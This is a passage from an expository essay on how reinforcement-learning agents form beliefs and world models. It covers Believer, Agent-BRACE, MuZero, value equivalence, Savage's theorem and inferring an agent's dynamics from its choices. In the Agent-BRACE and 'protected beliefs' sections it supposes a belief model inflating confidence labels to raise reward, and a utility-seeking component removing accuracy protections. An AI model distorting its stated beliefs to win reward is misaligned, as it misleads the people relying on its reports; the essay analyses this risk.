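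3. It learns a policy that receives the current observation and the samples, and treats the belief as a fixed part of its surroundings.

The second phase also uses a variational bound, but its training data include the encoded states, so we can compare the predictions with what was true. When Wang and colleagues plotted the samples, those from an agent that had asked the sphinx formed a cluster for the correct box, while those from an agent that hadn't were spread over all the clusters.

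This way of learning helps most when gathering information carries a high penalty. An agent that doesn't yet know how to use the sphinx's answer only loses points by asking, so it tends to stop asking before it learns. But the answer immediately improves its prediction of the state. When asking was free, all the methods Wang and colleagues compared found a nearly optimal strategy. When the penalty for asking was 0.3, only Believer did. It also had the best results in four other environments. In one, the sphinx gives a random answer half of the time. If a random answer names each box equally often, the named box is correct with probability 0.67 after one answer and 0.89 after two that agree. As in the tiger problem, the agent therefore needs to know more than which state is most likely.

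Believer learns beliefs separately from a policy, but its beliefs still depend on the reward, because the first phase discards everything that doesn't affect the reward. A version that modelled the whole image failed in the sphinx game, because a model can get nearly all of the image right and still be wrong about which box is correct.

### Forcing predictions through the summary

Gao and colleagues try to get a good summary of the history without showing the agent the true state. They don't let the predictor read the history itself, because if it did, it could predict perfectly even with an empty summary. They say that Dreamer's original design also prevents this bypass, but that Dreamer 4 (2025) partly allows it, because its predictions depend on the whole sequence of past latents.

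They also claim the converse, that if predictions based only on the summary and the action are as good as possible, the summary must be sufficient for predicting the next observation. This holds if each history always leads to the same summary, but it fails if the model draws its summary at random. In the tiger problem, a model could write "left" with probability 0.85 after one sound from the left and 0.97 after two. Averaged over these draws, its predictions of the next sound are as good as possible, but you can't tell from the word "left" which history came before. Gao and colleagues avoid this in their tests by always taking the model's most likely wording.

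Sufficiency for predicting the next observation is also a weak requirement. In the RRXOR process, a summary could drop the first bit of a triple and still predict the second as well as possible. The agent would notice the loss only one step later, when predicting the third.

A language model summarizes the history as a list of facts, then writes a new summary from the old one and the action, and finally predicts the next observation from the new summary and the action. Gradients can't pass through written text, so Gao and colleagues train the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes several candidates at each stage, and each candidate's reward is the average score of the predictions that follow from it.

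They tested the method in text-based games, scoring lists of facts from 0 to 1 with a measure that penalises both missing and invented facts. In the harder situations of one game, their largest model scored 0.71 for predicting the next observation and 0.53 for its summaries. A version that could also read the history predicted about equally well, scoring 0.69, but its summaries were a worse record of the world, scoring 0.43. A version that used numerical latents and a variational bound scored only 0.55 for its predictions.

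The advantage grew when the model had to predict further ahead. After nine steps, a smaller model's summaries scored 0.21, twice as high as summaries from the version with access to the history, though both scores are low. The experiments don't include planning or control. The summaries are called "textual belief states" but contain no probabilities, so each one is a single guess unless the model also records the evidence for it.

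### Beliefs in sentences, with labels

The agent in *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) consists of two language models and expresses its uncertainty in words. The belief model writes short statements about the environment and assigns each statement one of seven labels, from "confirmed" through "probable" and "possible" to "unknown". It is instructed not to write down plans or intentions. The policy model receives the belief model's statements, the goal and the latest observation, but not the history.

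Singh and colleagues trained the agent on one type of text game and tested it on three. With a base model of four billion parameters, the agent won 79.3% of the games on average, while a model trained on the same reward that acted directly from the full history won 74.0%. In the cooking game, however, the direct model won more often, 75.5% to 69.0%. The labels seem to matter, since the agent's average fell to 65.3% when the belief model could only write "confirmed" or "unknown". With a different base model of three billion parameters, the average fell less, from 72.8% to 68.3%.

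These labels are not yet reliable probabilities. Singh and colleagues assign a number to each label and calculate the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The score improves from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 after 14 steps. Even 0.28 is worse than 0.25, the score for giving every statement a probability of one half, although they write that the score stays below 0.25. Part of the problem is that they count "unknown" as a probability of zero, although between 54% and 68% of the statements with this label were true. The top two labels did much better, with over 90% of their statements true.

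Even accurate labels would leave out how the statements are related. If the key is "possibly" in the kitchen and "possibly" in the hall, the labels don't show that finding it in one room rules out the other.

### Where the reward gets in

The systems differ in what they pass on and in how much the task affects it.

| System | What the policy or predictor receives | True state used in training? | Where the task reward enters |
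|---|---|---|---|
| Sekar and colleagues | memory and one draw of the latent | no | after exploration |
| Avalos and colleagues | parameters of a distribution | yes | in the learned model |
| Wang and colleagues | samples and the current observation | yes | in the choice of features |
| Gao and colleagues | a list of facts | no | nowhere |
| Singh and colleagues | labelled statements, the goal and the current observation | yes, through a judge | in the belief update and its training |

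In Agent-BRACE, the belief model receives the goal at every update and is instructed to cover every object that matters for the goal. This limits what the agent has beliefs about. The goal can also be legitimate evidence. If the goal of a game is to find a brass key, the game probably contains one, and a Bayesian would take that into account.

The training is harder to reconcile with the separation principle. The belief model receives a reward when another language model judges that its statements match the true state of the game, but also when the policy wins. Suppose the policy only searches places labeled "probable" or higher. The belief model might then help it win by labeling a chest "probable" when the evidence supports only "possible". The judge gives half credit for a true statement with the wrong label, so the exaggeration reduces the reward for accuracy but may still increase the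 total reward. A further reward encourages the belief model to use all seven labels equally often, whatever the evidence is.

Singh and colleagues also trained a version without the judge's rewards. It averaged 75.3%, compared with 79.3% for the version with them, but it won 82% instead of 69% in the cooking game. Rewarding the belief model for accuracy helped in two of the games and was associated with worse results in the third.

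## A model too small for its world: when what to represent depends on the goal

An agent can compute the exact belief state without considering its reward, but an agent with limited memory may be unable to store the whole belief state. Rosas accepts in his post that inference and control can then stop being separate, so that what the agent represents starts to depend on its goal.

### One bit of memory

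Suppose the parcel robot sees every evening whether the corridor lamp is on or off and whether the next parcel is in the left or right locker. All four combinations are equally common. Overnight, the lamp changes with probability 0.01 and the parcel independently changes lockers with probability 0.1. The robot can store only one bit overnight, and in the morning it has to act before it can look again.

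It may get either of two jobs. In the locker job, it earns a point if the first locker it opens contains the parcel. In the lamp job, it earns a point if it brings a torch when the lamp is off, or leaves the torch behind when the lamp is on. The table gives the expected log loss for predicting both features and the expected points for each job.

| What the robot stores | Log loss (bits) | Locker job | Lamp job |
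|---|---|---|---|
| Both features (two bits) | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The lamp | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| The parcel's locker | 1.47 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

With two bits, the robot is ready for both jobs. With only one bit, the most accurate predictor stores the lamp, which is the steadier feature. But this predictor is useless for the locker job, because a robot using it has to choose a locker at random.

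Both one-bit robots weigh their evidence correctly. A robot that stores the parcel's locker gives that locker a probability of 0.9 and each state of the lamp a probability of 0.5, as Bayes's rule requires given the stored bit. So the reward affects which evidence the robot should keep, but not how it should weigh that evidence. The first effect refutes Rosas's claim that a designer can build the inference part without knowing the reward.

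### Accurate models that plan badly

Neural world models hold far more than one bit, but their accuracy is still an unreliable guide to how well an agent can plan with them. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 models of a cart that has to balance a pole and 2,400 models of a running cheetah. They compared the likelihood each model assigned to data with the reward a planner earned using it. Planners tended to earn more with more accurate models when they measured likelihood on data from expert runs, but there was no clear relationship when the data covered the whole state space.

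They also deliberately tried to break the relationship between likelihood and reward. They started with a cart model that earned a reward of 176 (expert runs earn more than 179) and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

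As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training examples closer to the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Models trained only on points very close to that trajectory did worse, because the planner sometimes strays from it.

A survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reports that a model's predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the actions chosen using it. One response is to train the model and the policy on the same objective, which in *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) is a lower bound on the expected reward. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from the model's predictions. The model learns to make its predictions look real to the classifier, and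 the policy learns to avoid states where they don't.

### Models that only have to get the values right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, go further and drop the requirement that a model predict the next state correctly. Many planners use a model only to compute updates of the form

(T v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

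where v assigns a number to each state, usually an estimate of future reward. The expectation is over the action that a policy chooses and the next state that the model predicts. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same updates for all of them. A planner that uses only these policies and functions can't tell the two models apart.

How much this leaves open depends on the size of the two sets. In the building with ten rooms and four doors per room, the dynamics have 360 free probabilities, nine for each combination of room and door. Requiring the updates to be right for every policy but only one function v fixes 40 of them. Each further function fixes up to 40 more, so after nine suitably different functions only the true dynamics remain. Grimm and colleagues prove the general version of this result. New rewards bring new functions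 v, so a model that has to work for every reward must capture the full dynamics.

A three-state example from their appendix shows what a small model gains. The agent earns 1 point whenever it enters state 1. It always returns to state 1 from states 2 and 3, so in state 1 it should choose the action more likely to keep it there. The agent's model can represent only distributions in which states 1 and 3 are equally likely.

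| Probabilities of states 1, 2 and 3 | Action a | Action b | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |
| Best fit by likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | b |
| Best fit by value | 0.5, 0.0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |

An agent that always chooses a earns 0.71 points per step, while one that always chooses b earns 0.63. The model fitted by value leads to the better action even though it describes the world very poorly. It rules out an event that happens 40% of the time, so its log loss is infinite, and it would badly mislead an agent that later had to avoid state 2.

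Grimm and colleagues compared the two ways of fitting a model in two small grid worlds and on the cart with the pole. Models fitted by value led to better policies than models fitted by likelihood, especially when the models' capacity was severely restricted. Some of these comparisons gave fitting by value an advantage, because its functions v were true value functions computed from the real dynamics. But it also did better with functions drawn from the class the agent could represent, which don't require knowing the real dynamics.

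### MuZero

MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, applies a similar principle on a large scale. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes its three learned functions. The first encodes the current observation as a latent state. The second takes a latent state and an action, and returns the next latent state and a reward. The third takes a latent state and returns its value and a *policy prior*, which assigns a probability to each action. MuZero chooses a move by running a tree search that uses the second function in place of the game's rules.

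In training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, runs its model forward with the same actions and compares three predictions with a target at every step:

- The predicted reward should match the reward MuZero received.
- The predicted value should match the rewards that followed, plus the search's estimate of what came after them.
- The policy prior should match how often the search tried each action.

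No term in the loss compares the latent state with the next image, so a detail that doesn't affect the predictions the model is trained to make can disappear from the latent state without increasing the loss. A model like Dreamer's has to reconstruct that detail.

MuZero's models are less general than value equivalence would allow. He and colleagues trained 80 agents on three games and checked how well their models predicted the total reward of different action sequences. The predictions were accurate a step or two ahead but got worse over longer sequences, even for the policy that had collected the data. They were also worse for sequences that this policy was unlikely to choose. When the search used the model alone, without the policy prior or the learned values, it failed completely in two games. In the third it worked to some extent, but much less well than a search with the true dynamics.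 The policy prior seems to help partly by keeping the search where the model is accurate.

Rewards carry little information for a model to learn from, a problem that the capacity argument for value equivalence does not address. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested MuZero on new levels of 16 video games, with the rewards unchanged. Its average score was 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training it to reconstruct images as well raised this to 0.57, and training it to predict its own future latent states raised it to 0.64. Without such additions, its latent states in one game stopped capturing the position of the player's character a few steps ahead, although that position matters for the score. EfficientZero, a successor described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also predicts its own latent states.

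### Reductions that suit every goal

Some parts of a model can be dropped whatever the goal. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies how far a world model can shrink before an agent could notice. The work is meant for people who test AI agents in simulation before releasing them, and who want the simulation to be accurate without taking too much computation. The title refers to the thought experiment of a brain in a vat, which receives its signals from a computer and may be unable to tell.

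They define the agent's *interface* as the probabilities of all sequences of outcomes, given each sequence of actions. If two world models produce the same interface, no agent can distinguish them, however capable it is. Suppose a robot turns over cards from a shuffled pack, sees only their colours and can reshuffle the pack at any time. A simulation that tracks the order of the cards needs about 8 × 10⁶⁷ states. One that only counts the red and black cards already turned over needs 729, and gives each sequence of colours the same probability as the larger simulation does. The smaller simulation is enough for any reward that depends only on the colours the robot sees and the actions it takes, but not for a reward that depends on where the ace of spades is.

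The smallest model that can simulate a world may not be one an agent could use. In the tiger problem, two states, one for each position of the tiger, are enough to generate the sounds. But the agent can't see the tiger, so a model it can compute from its own observations needs a separate state for every value of the counter n, which has no upper limit. Rosas and colleagues prove that all world models an agent can compute in real time reduce to one smallest model, called the ε-transducer, whose states are the causal states of computational mechanics. This model is useful for interpretability because it shows which distinctions an agent with this interface could learn to make.

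A simulation can sometimes be even smaller if its states have *quasi-probabilities*, which add up to one but may be negative. Three states might have the weights 0.7, 0.5 and −0.2. If the outcomes never distinguish the second from the third, their combined weight is 0.3, an ordinary probability. But −0.2 can't be how often the simulated world is in the third state, so testers can't interpret the model, even though it uses less memory. Some testers also want to run a model backwards to find out what led to a bad outcome, which imposes further requirements. Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single world model is best for all these purposes.

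These reductions lose nothing the agent could observe, so they don't depend on its goals. Goals matter only when the agent has less memory than the smallest such model needs, as with the robot that can store one bit.

### Should beliefs be protected from goals?

If goals can influence what an agent represents, they might also corrupt its beliefs. For example, a belief model might be rewarded for labelling a chest "probable" when the evidence supports only "possible". One safeguard is to judge beliefs only by their accuracy and to use the reward only for judging actions. Abram Demski discussed this kind of protected epistemic layer on LessWrong in connection with credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a system were responsible for a good result.

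Demski was suspicious of this design because a system that maximises utility when it looks at the world and accuracy when it looks at its beliefs seemed to him to be two agents with different aims. He doubted that it would "tile", or choose to build successors with the same design. If a less accurate belief would yield more utility, the part that maximises utility has a reason to remove the protection on accuracy.

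Vanessa Kosoy replied that this separation doesn't exist for agents with *incomplete hypotheses*. An incomplete hypothesis describes some features of the world and assigns no probabilities to the others, so it suits an agent that can't model everything. According to Kosoy, the rule for updating such hypotheses depends on the utility function and, in some sense, even on the policy.

Suppose a signal beside the ramp shows green or red each morning with equal probability. The robot's hypothesis is that the ramp is wet after at most one of the two colours. This allows three environments: wet after green, wet after red, and never wet. After green, the robot can drive fast or slowly. Driving fast earns 10 points on a dry ramp and 0 on a wet one, while driving slowly earns 7 points on a dry ramp and 4 on a wet one. After red, the robot has no choice and receives R points if the ramp is dry and 0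 if it is wet.

Kosoy's agent judges a plan by its result in the worst environment that the hypothesis allows. (In her full definition, environments have degrees of membership between 0 and 1, and those with lower degrees count for less.) It updates in two steps:

1. It finds the environment in which even the best plan earns least.
2. After the signal, it considers each possible condition of the ramp and combines it with what this worst environment implies for the *other* colour. If the hypothesis allows the combination, the condition remains possible.

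Let R be 2. The best plan earns 3 points on average if the ramp is wet after green, 5 if it is wet after red, and 6 if it is never wet. The worst environment is therefore "wet after green", in which the ramp is dry after red. When the signal shows green, the ramp could still be wet or dry, because the hypothesis allows either along with a dry ramp after red. The robot drives slowly, which guarantees 4 points.

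Now let R be 20. The three averages become 12, 5 and 15, so the worst environment is "wet after red". When the signal shows green, a wet ramp would mean the ramp is wet after both colours, which the hypothesis rules out. The robot concludes that the ramp is dry and drives fast.

The hypothesis and the signal are the same in both cases. The robot's beliefs about the ramp differ only because of a payoff on red mornings, which it can no longer receive that day. A Bayesian who thinks the three environments are equally likely would put the probability of a wet ramp at 1/3 after seeing green, whatever R is.

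Kosoy's rule is useful, though, because it makes the agent stick to the plan that was best in advance. An agent that instead kept every condition compatible with the green signal would drive slowly in both cases. With R = 20, the average it could guarantee before seeing the signal would then fall from 5 points to 3.5.

So beliefs can depend on utility without making the agent incoherent, but in this example the dependence arises because the agent has no probabilities for the three environments and prepares for the worst. Calling the robot's certainty that the ramp is dry a belief also means giving up part of the decision-theoretic definition. The certainty explains the robot's choice, but the robot didn't reach it by conditioning, and a cleaner deciding whether to bring a mop should not rely on it.

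### When the goal changes

The main argument for a model that doesn't depend on the goal is that nobody knows all the goals it will serve. The commenter who told Rosas that beliefs about irrelevant matters waste computation also pointed out that it is hard to predict which facts will be useful, because humans live in so many different ways. For example, knowledge of rocks was of little use until people began to smelt metal.

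A model shaped by one reward can fail under another in two ways. It may have dropped a feature the new reward depends on, as when the robot that stored the parcel's locker is given the lamp job. Or its data may not cover the actions needed to earn the new reward, as with the Dreamer agent that had only learned to make the cheetah run forwards. MuZero can fail in both ways.

Anand and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm. They trained MuZero on 10 or 45 tasks, such as pushing an object or picking it up, and then gave it tasks with new reward functions. The table shows MuZero's success rates with and without an extra loss for reconstructing images. Practice on the new tasks took 10 million frames, compared with 50 million for the original training.

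| Agent | Training tasks | New tasks, no practice | New tasks, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, 10 tasks | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| With reconstruction, 10 tasks | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% |
| MuZero, 45 tasks | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| With reconstruction, 45 tasks | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |

Without practice, MuZero did poorly on the new tasks. With practice, it learned them faster than an agent that started from scratch, so it could reuse some of what it had learned. Anand and colleagues suggest that value-equivalent models may be poorly suited to new tasks, but this can't be the only problem, because in their own results adding image reconstruction made almost no difference to the scores without practice. With or without reconstruction, MuZero learned from data about the old tasks and had to discover the new reward by trial and error, whereas the planner in reward-free exploration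 is told the reward. The low scores therefore don't show how well a planner that knew the new reward would do with MuZero's model.

An agent with a single fixed task may need only a narrow model. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) treats a world model's overfitting to the situations its policy encounters as acceptable when there is only one task, but considers fixing the mismatch critical when the environment changes.

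If the robot with one bit knows how often each job comes up, it can calculate what to store. It should store the parcel's locker if more than 55% of its jobs are locker jobs, and the lamp otherwise. If it knows nothing about its future jobs, it might minimise prediction loss instead, but this also favours some goals over others. It would store the lamp because the lamp is easy to predict, even if no job ever involved it.

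## What an agent's choices reveal about its beliefs

In decision theory, a belief is partly defined by its role in explaining choices, so an observer who knows enough of an agent's choices should be able to work out its beliefs without looking inside it. Leonard Savage's theorem shows that if the choices are consistent with one another, the observer can recover the probabilities the agent acts on, however inaccurate they are. A newer theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that the observer can recover the true dynamics of the environment if the agent succeeds at many goals.

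### Measuring a probability with coin tosses

Suppose three of the parcel robot's first four trips over the ramp ended in room B. An observer wants to know what probability the robot assigns to the next trip ending there too. She can't ask it, and she doesn't want to assume that it assigns a probability to anything else.

The observer first needs a scale for measuring the robot's probabilities. She offers it a choice between 10 points if a coin lands heads and 10 points if it lands tails. If the robot is indifferent, it treats the two sides as equally probable. Ten tosses give 1,024 possible sequences, and if the robot is also indifferent about which sequence wins the prize, it gives each one a probability of 1/1,024. The observer then offers a choice between 10 points if the next trip ends in B and 10 points if the tosses produce a sequence from a list. If the robot prefers betting on the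 ramp to betting on a list of 682 sequences, but prefers a list of 683 to the ramp, its probability that the trip ends in B is between 0.666 and 0.667. A Bayesian robot with a uniform prior would make these choices, because the mean of its posterior is 2/3. A robot that uses the best-fitting value, 3/4, would be indifferent between the ramp and a list of 768 sequences.

In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring belief by bets. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later derived utilities from choices between lotteries with known probabilities. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), Savage combined the two approaches.

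### Savage's theorem

In Savage's theory, an agent ranks *acts*. An act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Thoma explains that states are conditions outside the agent's control that matter for what it should do. The robot's next room can't be a state in this sense, because it depends on which door the robot takes. But we can define a state as a complete list of where each trip through each door would end. A policy is then an act, because the policy and the list together determine everything that happens.

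Savage's main axioms are:

- The agent can compare any two acts, and its comparisons are transitive.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some of the states, the agent's ranking of them doesn't depend on what that shared outcome is.
- The agent ranks two outcomes in the same way whatever event they depend on, unless it treats the event as impossible.
- Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.
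- The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
- The states can be divided so finely that changing an act's outcome in any one part never reverses a strict preference. A long series of coin tosses provides such a division.

Many writers call the second axiom the *sure-thing principle*. Savage's example was a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. Baccelli and Hartmann point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage himself used the name for an informal idea that motivates both the second and third axioms.

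If there are finitely many outcomes, an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when its ranking of acts matches their ranking by expected utility under some probability distribution and utility function. The reference article *Savage's subjective expected utility model* adds that the probability distribution is unique, and that the utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

The uniqueness of the probabilities depends on the assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Suppose a robot considers B and C equally probable but values a point twice as much when the trip ends in B. It ranks bets that award x points in B and y points in C by ½ × 2x + ½ × y, which produces the same ranking as ⅔x + ⅓y. It therefore makes the same choices as a robot that gives B a probability of 2/3 and values all points equally. Both robots satisfy Savage's axioms. This is less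 of a problem with an artificial planner, because the observer often knows the reward function.

### Any single model passes

A planner that maximises expected reward under one model ranks every policy with the same probabilities. If it solves its planning problem exactly, its choices are therefore consistent in the way Savage requires, and it chooses as if its model were its probability distribution. A finite model doesn't satisfy Savage's last axiom by itself, but the observer can add coin tosses to satisfy it.

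The axioms place no condition on where the model came from, so it could come from reward-free exploration, least squares or a guess. The robot with slippery wheels satisfies them too, because it drove away from the lift exactly as an agent certain of the wrong estimate would. So does the agent in the example by Grimm and colleagues, whose model ruled out a common event.

Passing Savage's test is therefore evidence that an agent's choices are consistent, but not that it knows anything about the world. Richens and colleagues stress the same point about theorems of this kind. An observer can fit a model and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing about the world.

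### A planner that prepares for the worst model

A planner that holds a set of models can fail the test. Suppose the next parcel is in the left, middle or right locker. The robot knows that the left locker gets 40% of the parcels and that each of the others gets at least 10%, but not how those two share the remaining 60%. Its models therefore give the middle locker any probability from 0.1 to 0.5, and the right locker the rest of the 0.6. The robot may open one locker and earns a point if it finds the parcel. It chooses the locker with the highest expected score under that locker's worst model.

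Sometimes a colleague empties the right-hand locker. If the parcel was there, the robot also gets the point, whichever of the other two lockers it opens.

| | Open the left locker | Open the middle locker | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No colleague | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 | left |
| Colleague empties the right locker | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.6 | middle |

The colleague's help has the same effect on both options, but it reverses the robot's choice, which violates the sure-thing principle. No single probability distribution explains both choices, because the first requires the left locker to be more probable than the middle one and the second requires the opposite. Daniel Ellsberg described this pattern in 1961 with bets on coloured balls, and many people choose this way.

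The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) gave axioms that fit such an agent. In their theory of *maxmin expected utility*, the agent ranks each act by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in a set gives it. They require that mixing two acts with a third preserve their ranking only when the third act has the same outcome in every state. They also assume that if the agent ranks two acts equally, it ranks a mixture of them at least as high. For example, the robot's lowest probability of finding the parcel is 0.1 whether it opens the middle locker or the right one, but if it tosses a coin to decide between them, the probability is 0.3 under every model. An agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers such a coin toss to both options.

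The robot's choices still reveal what it is unsure about. It will give up at most 0.1 points for a ticket worth one point if the parcel is in the middle locker, and at most 0.5 points for a ticket worth one point if it isn't. If the robot had a single probability for the middle locker, these two amounts would add up to 1. They add up to 0.6, and the 0.4 difference is the width of the robot's range of probabilities for that locker, which runs from 0.1 to 0.5.

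### Prices before and after the evidence

Savage's axioms all concern preferences at a single time. They determine how an agent should bet on one event *given* another, but not whether it will still bet that way after the other event happens. An agent can therefore satisfy the axioms at every moment and use any rule to revise its beliefs from one moment to the next.

In the ramp example, a ticket pays 100 points if the second of the robot's next two trips ends in B. The robot can agree on a price before the first trip, with the deal cancelled unless that trip ends in a particular room, or it can wait and set a price after the first trip.

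| | First trip ends in B: agreed before | set after | First trip ends in C: agreed before | set after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 71.4 | 71.4 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Best-fitting value, refitted after each trip | 75 | 80 | 75 | 60 |

The second robot treats 3/4 as the exact probability, so in advance it thinks the first trip can't tell it anything about the second. It then refits its model anyway. Before the first trip, a trader who knows this can agree to buy the ticket from the robot for 75 if that trip ends in B, and to sell it the ticket for 75 if the trip ends in C. After the robot refits, he can sell the ticket back for 80 in the first case or buy it back for 60 in the second. The robot is certain to lose either 5 points or 15.

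The example shows that a model can satisfy one part of the decision-theoretic definition of belief without satisfying another. The robot's refitted point estimate explains its choices at each moment, but the estimate doesn't change by conditioning. Few robots will meet such a trader, and after several hundred trips the two prices would be almost equal.

### Recovering the dynamics from choices between goals

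Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is competent, rather than that it has consistent preferences, which they think current systems lack. The environment has fixed dynamics and finitely many states, all of which the agent can see and can reach from one another. The agent has at least two actions. Given a goal of at most n steps, such as visiting one room and then another, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy. Goals can also offer alternatives, and the agent's choice between them reveals the dynamics.

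Suppose the true probability that a trip over the ramp ends in B is 0.75. The observer asks the robot to turn left or right, then take the ramp 20 times. If it turned left, it succeeds by ending up in B *at most* k times. If it turned right, it succeeds by ending up in B *more than* k times. There is no time limit, so the robot can always get back to the ramp, and its chances of success depend only on the ramp.

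| k | Turn left: at most k | Turn right: more than k | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.21 | 0.79 | right |
| 14 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 15 | 0.59 | 0.41 | left |
| 16 | 0.77 | 0.23 | left |

An optimal robot switches from right to left at k = 15, so the observer infers a probability of 15/20 = 0.75. If δ is 0.4, the robot may choose the worse alternative whenever that alternative's chances are at least 60% of the better one's. The robot can then make mistakes at k = 14 and k = 15 but not at k = 13 or k = 16, so the observer's estimate is between 0.70 and 0.80. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the full dynamics.

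If p is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the ramp, the bound is 0.065 if n = 100 and δ = 0.1. It is about the same, 0.061, for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 1,000 steps. Long goals are therefore very revealing even when the agent usually fails. Rare events are harder to recover. If a door leads to the staircase once in 1,000 trips, the bound for n = 100 and δ = 0.1 is 0.0047, almost five times the probability, so the agent may never have learned about the staircase.

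Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and longer records produced more capable agents. The average error of the recovered dynamics fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked on average. But the environment was tiny, and the agents faced exactly the kind of goal the procedure needs.

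### Randomness and hidden states

The theorem requires a deterministic agent. If the robot chooses its first turn by tossing a coin, it will achieve at least half of the best possible success rate on each of these goals without knowing anything about the ramp. Cifuentes extends the result to agents that randomise, but only if δ is below 1/2, and the error still shrinks like 1/√n.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for a deterministic agent. An observer can let the robot choose between trying to end up in B on r trips in a row and trying to end up in C on a single trip. With p = 0.75, the robot prefers four Bs (probability 0.316) to one C (0.25), but prefers one C to five Bs (0.237). If the robot is optimal, these two choices mean that p⁴ is at least 1 − p and p⁵ is at most 1 − p, so p is between 0.724 and 0.755. With goals of this type, the error falls almost as fast as 1/n.

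Cifuentes's extension to hidden states does not recover a belief state. In the proof, the robot makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random until it has made enough trips. Moving at random works because there is no time limit and the goals refer to the true states, so the robot can succeed without knowing what those states are. It only has to know the transition probability. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false.

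### The agent's uncertainty is missing

The procedure gives the observer a single numerical estimate for each transition, with a bound on how far that estimate may be from the truth. The bound does not measure how sure the agent is.

A Bayesian robot that has seen three of four trips end in B can make the same choices as a robot that is certain the probability of B is 0.70. The Bayesian assigns a probability of 0.47 to at most 13 Bs in 20 trips and 0.56 to at most 14. The other robot assigns 0.39 and 0.58. Both switch at k = 14, so they make the same choice for every k, and the observer infers 0.70 for both. She could distinguish them with other bets, such as one on at least 19 Bs in 20 trips, to which the Bayesian assigns a probability of 0.09 and the other robot less than 0.01.

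The assumption of competence also means that the agent has little uncertainty for its choices to reveal. With goals of 1,000 trips, the Bayesian robot would switch at about 686, but about 750 trips actually end in B. If it had to choose between at most 700 and more than 700, it would choose at most 700, which almost never happens. An agent that does well at such long goals must already have a precise estimate of the dynamics. The theorem therefore applies to agents that have finished learning, but a posterior matters most during learning.

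Richens and colleagues also describe a variant that is closer to Savage. If we assume the agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own model*, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. A robot that wrongly believes p = 0.9 would switch at k = 18, and the observer would infer 0.9. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

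### What an agent has to remember

In all of these results, the agent faces one environment. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that could be in any of several environments, called domains, and isn't told which. For example, the parcel robot might reach a junction that looks the same in two buildings, but the depot is behind the east door in one and the west door in the other. A robot that does well in both must reach the junction with something different in its memory in each building.

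The theorem puts a number on this difference. Let ε be the most the agent loses in any domain compared with the best policy for it, g the loss from taking a wrong door, and ρ the least probability with which a good policy reaches the junction. Without discounting, the total variation distance between the agent's memories in the two domains is at least

1 − 2ε / (ρg)

For example, suppose every good policy reaches the junction and choosing the wrong door loses 1 point. If the agent loses at most 0.1 points, the distance is at least 0.8. This holds even if the agent doesn't use Bayes's rule or have an explicit model. Nayebi's theorem about memory is similar, but here the agent must remember a difference in the dynamics.

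The memory could consist of a single bit that stands for the building. To recover more, Yamin and colleagues assume that the memory also predicts the values of extra goals that test where each action leads. Under this assumption, an observer can decode the local dynamics from the memory, which is unsurprising because those values are expectations over the next state.

An experiment in ForkWorld, a small grid world, tested these ideas. A corridor leads to a fork with a goal at the end of one arm, and in half of the episodes the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. On the agents' first visit to the fork, a linear probe of their memory did no better than chance at predicting whether the actions were swapped (0.48 accuracy). After they had tried an arm and come back, the probe's accuracy was between 0.97 and 1.00 for agents with memory and 0.50 for an agent without. The agents with memory reached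 the goal in 75% to 88% of the episodes, while the agent without memory reached it in 19%.

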